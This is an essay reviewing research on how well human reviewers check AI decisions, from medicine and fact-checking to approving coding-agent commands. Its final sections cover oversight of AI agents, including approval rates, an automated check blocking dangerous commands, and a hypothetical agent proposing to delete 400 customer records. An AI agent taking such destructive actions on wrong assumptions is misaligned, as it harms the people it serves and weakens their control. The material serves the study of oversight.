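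Hiring reviewers who are sceptical of AI might not help, since physicians with a low opinion of AI were not significantly less influenced by the labels in the first experiment. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been acting sensibly, because they knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable, and doctors learn to follow established classifications. These reasons justify the physicians' treatment decisions better than they justify their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results.

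Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT while working through six fictitious cases, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm. *Do as AI say* (2021) proposes more specific training, in which reviewers practise on cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses, but leaves open how to design it.

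### Judging before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to have reviewers give their own judgement before they see the system's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 members of the public in Spain. Each read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendant's probability of guilt was low, medium or high. A supposed AI gave the right answer in two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half saw its answer before giving their own judgement, and half saw it afterwards.

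| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement right when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgements right in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's wrong answer | 43% | 34% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's mistake, but they also went without its help when it was right. Much of the protection disappeared once they saw the AI's wrong answer. Only 43% of them then answered correctly, and their difference from the other group could easily have been due to chance. Few people in either group gave the AI's wrong answer. More often they answered "medium", which also counted as an error.

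An office that asks for a first judgement should therefore keep it. If that judgement differs from the system's, the office could send the case to a second reviewer instead of asking the first to reconsider alone, much as breast screening programmes hold a consensus meeting. Agudo and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but they repeated their experiment with 260 people and clearer witness statements. Judging first again helped when the AI was wrong. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first rated the defendant's guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's answer.

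### The same weight on every piece of advice

A reviewer who resists automation bias may still use advice badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to settle on

final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast,

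with the same weight w for every product.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, the manager predicts 140, and she always splits the difference. If she expects 140 because she knows of a festival that isn't in the algorithm's data, she should keep her own figure. If she has no extra information and forecasts less accurately than the algorithm, she should accept 100. Splitting the difference gives 120, which is 20 too low in the first case and 20 too high in the second. In the experiment, this habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

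The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave too little weight to the AI on average, but correcting that average would not be enough, because reviewers need to know when they have information the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ways to help. Telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, reduced prediction error by 25%. Encouraging them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information reduced it by 34%.

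In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) suggest asking the manager how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't have, instead of asking her for a forecast. She would answer 40 if she knew about the festival and zero if she knew nothing the algorithm didn't. The researchers prove that this question produces more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The question keeps the manager's mistakes about ordinary demand, which the algorithm already predicts well, out of the result.

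None of this helps a reviewer who ignores good advice because she trusts her own judgment more. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of an esophageal disease, doctors ignored correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced doctors were more likely than others to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Changes that make people accept the system

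Some organisations let staff adjust a system's output mainly so that they will agree to use it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how this affects accuracy by asking 292 people to predict others' results on a maths test. Participants could take an estimate from an algorithm or from another person. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points.

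The adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova add in their own summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, that people were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and made smaller changes when they did. The participants were students at a technical university who worked from short profiles of strangers. They probably had no private information, and it is hard to recognise a large error without a good idea of the right answer.

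Greater acceptance could still be worth some lost accuracy if people would otherwise ignore a system that is much more accurate than they are. Here, people's own estimates were as good as the algorithm's, so choosing the algorithm more often did nothing to offset the harm from bad adjustments.

An organisation could also limit the size of adjustments. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. A limit would keep needless changes small, but it would also stop a reviewer from making a large change when she knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. She would need a separate way to make that change, perhaps by giving a fact that someone else could check.

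### When advice contains little that is new

Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment counted evidence twice when the AI's reading rested on the same shadow as their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice. They prove that

reduction in error = value of the AI's new information − loss from using its advice badly.

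The value of the new information is how much an ideal reasoner who knew everything the person knows would gain from the AI's answer. If the loss is larger than this gain, the person would decide better without the AI.

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on one flag alone, a patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag her using separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the AI's flag is based on exactly what the doctor saw, it adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes the chance is 83% might then treat about 14 healthy people for every ill one.

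Most advice falls between these extremes. In the general model, the person and the AI each combine pieces of evidence from a common pool, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Precision, written τ, is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let τ<sub>A</sub> be the AI's precision, τ<sub>H</sub> the person's, and τ<sub>0</sub> the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case. It follows from the model that advice helps a person who ignores the overlap only if

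τ<sub>A</sub> > (2λ − 1)(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>).

When the overlap is less than half, the right-hand side is negative, so any informative advice helps. Weak advice does harm when the overlap is more than half. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) for a person with a precision of 4 and prior knowledge with a precision of 1.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Together, 25% overlap | Together, 80% overlap |
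|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.163 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.180 |

With the weakest AI and 80% overlap, the AI's advice would reduce an ideal reasoner's error by 0.005, but double counting adds 0.013 to the person's error, so she does slightly worse with the AI than without it. With the strongest AI and the same overlap, she does better than she would alone, but no better than the AI would alone. Amin and colleagues find that at still higher overlap, having the AI advise the person is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide instead.

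They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, if the better version draws more evidence from the same sources. A hospital that bought a more accurate X-ray model would therefore still have the double-counting problem. It could reduce the overlap by giving the AI data the radiologist lacks, or by having the radiologist concentrate on evidence the AI cannot use.

The framework is theoretical, and nobody has yet checked its thresholds against real reviewers. It also assumes that people give the AI's evidence full weight, but the radiologists gave it much less.

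### Readers who barely react to the score

A reviewer whose decisions hardly change in response to the system cannot count its evidence twice. She also protects people from arbitrary choices in how developers built it. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models the same way, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

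When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These officers clearly did not copy the score, but the experiment does not rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter to an applicant because the university admitted only 5.4% of all applicants.

This result is reassuring about arbitrary scores, but it doesn't show that officers corrected the models' errors, because they may have ignored useful differences between scores as well as meaningless ones. The university used the score to direct officers' attention and set no cut-off for admission, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. An official who has only a score and a choice between two options may behave differently.

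### Giving reviewers less advice, or facts instead

If advice helps in some cases and harms in others, a designer can withhold it where it harms. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They randomly assigned each participant one of several recommendation algorithms. The best was designed to influence only the decisions people were unsure about. People using it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone, a result called complementarity.

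To build such a system, an organisation needs records of how cases turned out and of the mistakes its staff make without help. A system trained only to predict outcomes may make most of its recommendations about applicants whom the manager would have judged correctly anyway.

An algorithm can also highlight facts and leave the decision to the reviewer. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies a program that picks a few details from a long file. For a social grant, it might highlight that a deposit came from a former employer and covered three months' work. Such a fact is easier for the reviewer to check, and to combine with what she knows, than a score of 72.

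Guo and Spiess used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul to simulate how highlighting facts affects a decision-maker. Highlighting up to ten facts chosen separately for each home reduced the simulated decision-maker's loss by more than half, compared with always showing the same ones. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts. The simulated decision-maker assumed that anything not shown was typical, so a good program highlighted unusual facts and left out those that would mislead her.

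Highlighting is still only a proposal, because the simulation involved no real people. It may also cause a busy reviewer to miss an error if the program leaves out the one detail that makes a case an exception. To find that detail, she would need access to the whole file and time to read it.

### Less effort when the AI is better

A reviewer who expects the system to be right has less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a simple model of this choice. A recruiter can accept the AI's answer or make an effort that guarantees the right decision. She makes the effort only if the AI's chance of being wrong, multiplied by the value of a right decision to her, is greater than the burden of the effort.

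Suppose a recruiter thinks checking applications is worth the effort only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she checks every application and gets them all right. If a better AI is right 92% of the time, she stops checking and gets 92% right. The better AI makes the final decisions less accurate, though the recruiter is slightly better off because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost accuracy. Her employer might value that accuracy more than she does, and would then have to pay her to keep checking.

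Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to pick the candidates with strong mathematical skills, which he could verify from an international test. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time and effort on applications than those with the 75% AI, and made less accurate assessments.

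Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters' real mistake was to interfere with the AI's answers. On his reading of the results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Those with the better AI made less effort, but the effort they did make lowered their accuracy, since they would have reached 85% by accepting all its answers.

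Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment. It was clearest on a measure that included how confident recruiters felt, and even there it was barely statistically significant. The instructions also described the better AI more favorably, so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than to the AI's accuracy. He is more confident in the finding about time and effort.

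On this evidence, giving reviewers a deliberately worse AI would be a poor remedy. Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. It persisted in Dell'Acqua's study despite bonuses of up to $20, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did not improve significantly when offered $120. An employer should first find out whether its reviewers' effort improves decisions at all.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

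Even reviewers who are trying hard can miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of an American screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

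In any office whose system is improving, reviewers can miss a growing share of the errors. If they behaved like the people searching for tools, they would miss 16 of 100 errors in every 1,000 decisions. If a better system made only 10 errors, they would miss three. The better system would still leave fewer errors uncorrected, but reviewing 1,000 decisions would catch only seven errors instead of 84.

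Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that this happens because people who rarely find a target start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. They can still recognise targets, and they also raise fewer false alarms. A remedy that makes reviewers catch more errors (raising d in the review formula) may therefore also make them spoil more correct decisions (raising s).

In those experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert when they went back to searching for rare targets. An office could copy this by starting each shift with a batch of old cases in which the system was often wrong. No one has tested whether this method, which worked in a laboratory search task, also works for reviewing benefit claims.

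It could also plant known errors among the real cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes this for software security, as a way to measure what a reviewer overlooks. The key figure is

ρ = share of the system's own errors missed / share of planted errors missed.

If a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors and 50% of the system's own, ρ is 50/20, or 2.5, and she tends to fail in the same places as the system. The measure is only a proposal so far. A good score on planted errors can mislead because obvious mistakes invented by a manager may be much easier to spot than the plausible ones a system makes. The best errors to plant are ones the system has made. The office must also remove planted errors before anyone acts on the decision.

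Selective automation may also help, because it makes errors less rare among the cases people see. In Spain's AITIC trial, 0.8% of all the women had a known cancer, compared with 2.1% of those whose mammograms the AI passed to radiologists. Radiologists reading those mammograms found more cancers than usual, but they also had the AI's help, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seeing cancer more often.

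### Review in name only

Some reviewers miss errors because their employer gives them no chance to find any. In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software at Cigna, an American health insurer, checked whether a test or treatment matched a list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

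That is about 100 hours of work. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Without that time, the doctors could not have properly reviewed the claims, whatever their training or the design of their screens. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the process covered routine, low-cost services that patients had already received.

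Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Cigna's doctors were licensed and did sign the refusals, so a rule about who decides is not enough. California's law also requires the decision to take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Arizona went further with a 2025 law that, from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, but a regulator could check compliance by asking for the software's record of how long each file was open.

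A low rate of disagreement can also be a sign that reviewers are missing errors. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that Catalan officials disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Just 18% of the prisoners it called high-risk went on to reoffend. The ratings of the other 82% weren't necessarily wrong, since an 18% risk may be well above average. But the officials' screen did not show the 18% figure, and an official who took "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" would be badly mistaken.

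Some experimental evidence suggests that time helps. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people given longer to decide were less likely to stay close to an AI's wrong answer. Giving people extra time only when the AI had low confidence, together with an explanation, also helped. An office that can't spend two minutes on every claim could reserve extra time for low-confidence cases, provided the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

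The evidence on reviewers' authority to override is weaker. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation that the tool demanded. They still skipped a larger share of the investigations it had demanded by mistake than of the others, but nobody compared them with staff who could skip one without approval. Managers at some Polish job centres forbade overrides altogether. Reviewers can't correct errors under such a ban, but lifting it doesn't ensure that their overrides will be good.

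### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on a system for long enough may lose the ability to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. Doctors there had begun using an AI that points out polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers examined only colonoscopies done without the AI, comparing the three months before it was introduced with the three months after.

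The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the drop in detection. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI for three months or go without it, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The clinics also became busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the AI, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. With the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it arrived. Since this kind of AI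 usually raises detection, the lower rate suggests that something else had changed, although weaker skills could also have affected the examinations with AI.

The study therefore gives researchers reason to look for loss of skill, but it doesn't prove that it occurred. A stronger test would introduce the AI at randomly chosen clinics and, some months later, compare how well doctors there and at the other clinics perform without it.

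The obvious remedy is regular practice without the system. A clinic could turn the AI off on randomly chosen days, which would also let the clinic track its doctors' unaided performance. But patients examined on those days would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, so practice on recorded examinations may be better. The Polish study tested neither approach.

New staff may never learn the skill at all. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on medical students, warns that learners may gain only shallow knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a similar worry about child welfare staff who joined after the scoring tool was introduced. Trainees could assess cases on their own before seeing the system's answer, even in an office where experienced staff see it from the start. The office would lose some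 accuracy and time on those cases, and should treat that loss as part of training competent reviewers.

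## Does review still help when the system outperforms the reviewer?

A reviewer who has kept her skills and pays attention may be less accurate than the system she checks. She can still improve its decisions if most of her overrides are right, but this has been uncommon in experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments scored performance on different scales, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread). If marks on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average mark is 2.3 points lower.

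| Person and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people outperformed the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI outperformed people | −0.54 |

Two of the tasks show the pattern clearly because the same researchers ran both, using the same screens and participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

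In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments in which people outperformed the AI may have differed in other ways. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

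The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. The average also describes older systems. *Confirmation bias* notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The finding, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) takes from the meta-analysis, could mean that the losses were shrinking or that the later experiments covered different tasks.

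### Reviewers who never learn the right answer

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a version with this feedback.

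The combination of person and AI had an average effect size (g) of +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with whichever of the two did better alone, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help only people who can learn whether such explanations tend to accompany right answers.

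None of the experiments varied the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Even if feedback works, many offices, such as bail courts, cannot supply it.

### Doctors working with newer AI

Research on doctors has produced similar results. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

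*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which physicians could consult GPT-5.4 about a patient's care. This improved their performance modestly, but they still did worse than the leading models did alone. In many conversations, the AI made a good recommendation that the physician left out of the final plan. If the physicians had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the AI, because they knew things it had missed.

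Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors went further in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, arguing that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

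Their conclusion also depends on how doctors and AI divide the work. In nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, people made the final decision on every case, and only three assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. A reviewer who is worse than the system overall may still be better on some cases, and an office could send her only those.

### Which statements should people check?

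Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this approach on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). Two of them had also worked on the chest X-ray experiment. In July 2024, the three researchers asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win $20.

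Participants saw each statement next to a probability that it was true. The probabilities came from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated them.

They then estimated V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly when shown an AI probability of x. An office that simply follows the AI calls a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false if it is below. It is right 90% of the time when x is 0.9, and 80% of the time when x is 0.2. A person should therefore get the statement only if

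V(x) > max{x, 1 − x}.

When x was 0.5, following the AI was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When x was 0.81, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done better to copy the AI. People and the AI were equally accurate at x values of 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy was to let people decide between those values and the AI decide outside them.

An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI alone, because she could always follow its probability. These participants trusted their own research too much, and 29% of the statements they declared definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would have added only 0.1 points. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment seemed to have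 the opposite problem, so training that helps one group of reviewers may do little for another.

In September 2024 the researchers tried several policies on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
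| The AI when confident; otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

When people judged every statement with the AI's help, the results were worse than when the AI decided alone. Sending people only the doubtful statements gave better results than the AI alone. It also cut the average time they spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting the statements they never saw.

Showing people the AI's probability for the doubtful statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A probability near 50% contains little information. More elaborate ways of combining the AI's probability with people's own estimates would hardly have helped either. The researchers built a statistical model that used both, and it was right 75.3% of the time.

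### The same reviewers with a better AI

If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, researchers can measure V(x) once and use it to predict how accurate those people would be with a different AI. The September results supported this assumption fairly well, since every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. In the August 2026 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues applied the same V(x) to GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading model, with web search.

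| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having the same people decide everything would make little difference with GPT-4o but would lower accuracy by more than three points with Sol. A harmless review procedure could therefore become damaging when an office upgrades its software, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

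Under the best division, people still improve on full automation, but the gain shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 (the researchers calculated both before rounding). Sol's confidence is rarely low, and most of the statements it would pass on lie near the edges of the range, where people are barely better than the AI. For every 1,000 statements, people would check 139 and prevent about four errors, or one for every 35 checks, compared with one for every 20 with GPT-4o. At $10 a check, preventing an error would cost about $350, up from $200, which is still worth paying if an error costs $1,000.

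The prediction is uncertain because nobody has tested people with Sol, and the 2024 participants were members of the public. Professional fact-checkers might be better than Sol on more of the statements. But statements that are still hard for a much better AI may also be unusually hard for people. A hint of this appeared in the September experiment, where people without the AI's help did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also easier for them.

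Errors in the reference standard also make these results less certain. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database's official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If the other disagreements were similar, Sol would be plainly wrong on about 5% of statements instead of nearly 14%. People were scored against the same faulty answers, so they could be more or less useful than their scores suggest. When a system becomes this accurate, an office may learn more by having experts re-examine the system's apparent errors than by collecting more ordinary reviews.

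### Finding the cases where people are right

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar division in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using a fact-checking AI that could search the web. The AI correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini. Individual people recruited online judged 75.1% correctly, and the majority opinion of several people was correct for 80.6%.

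The AI checked each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

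They also tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. The only one that clearly improved accuracy was showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. People who saw this evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Combining their majority opinions with the AI's confident verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

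The benefit of that help did not last. In a later round, people from the same pool had improved at the task and scored 82.7% individually without assistance. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target". An office would have to retest its arrangements when its staff improve as well as when its software does.

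Later studies of more varied tasks found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions that involved long documents, expert knowledge or detecting deception. Dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, from 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to help identify them.

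Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a formula for how much an office could gain if it always knew whom to believe. Let Ω be the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI wrong, and R the share in which the AI is right and the person wrong. The largest possible improvement on the better of the two is

min{Ω, R}.

The researchers collected answers to 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when only one of them had it would have raised accuracy to 78%, 12.7 points above Sonnet's score.

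In practice, the researchers gained nothing on average across 260 combinations of question set, AI, form of help and measure of confidence. Even when they used the selection rule that did best on each combination's test questions, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Sonnet's stated confidence was only moderately informative. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

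Seeing Sonnet's suggestions also seemed to make people less useful as a check. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they chose from up to three of its suggested answers. They improved on the questions it got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and tracking only that figure would hide the loss. The study did not randomly assign people to the two conditions, so part of the difference may have other causes.

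A second AI would not necessarily be a better check than a person. Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to make the same mistakes. A perfect choice between their answers would have been right on 74.9% of the test questions, compared with 78% or 79% for either model paired with people. People's answers were sometimes better than the models', but nobody had a reliable way to tell when to use them.

### What the user of an AI agent knows

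In fact-checking, the person and the AI answer the same question, and the correct answer does not depend on what either of them wants. AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. Unlike someone checking a fact, the person who gives an agent a task partly decides what counts as doing it well.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy her customer records, and it proposes to delete 400 duplicates. She could not have written the code that found them, but she knows that many of the "duplicates" are relatives who share an email address, and that she has promised some customers to keep their records until their guarantees expire. She therefore has good reason to stop the agent, even though it is better at the task than she is.

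Jain and colleagues make a related argument about values. They say that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about people's preferences, and they doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. This is most convincing when it concerns the reviewer's own wishes. The shop owner is the authority on what she wants from the agent, but she can be as wrong as anyone about what her customers want or what the law permits.

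*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) offers some evidence on how people use this knowledge. It analysed 500,000 occasions on which users interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). When the agent stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and another 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague request.

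Such questions let users share what they know before the agent acts on a wrong assumption, much as the merchants improved a forecast before the algorithm used it. The figures do not show whether the agent asked at the right moments. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

### Approving every step

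When Anthropic did this research, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

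Users who did receive requests for approval agreed 97% of the time (Hightower, 2026). This does not in itself show carelessness, since most of an agent's actions are harmless. Testing whether users notice harmful actions requires deliberately including some among the requests.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid software developers. Partway through a session, each developer was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

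| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode stopped 937 dangerous commands and let 116 through. People caught about 5% of those 116, so adding human review would have raised the number stopped to 943. To stop those six additional commands, people would have had to answer every request in every session.

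The developers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline one would expect from the research on rare errors. But even the early rate was very low, so tiredness can't be the main reason they approved so many. They may have cared less about a test project than about their own work, and some may not have understood the commands.

The company's figures from real use show a similar pattern. Serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to use, and the sessions came from a set that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review.

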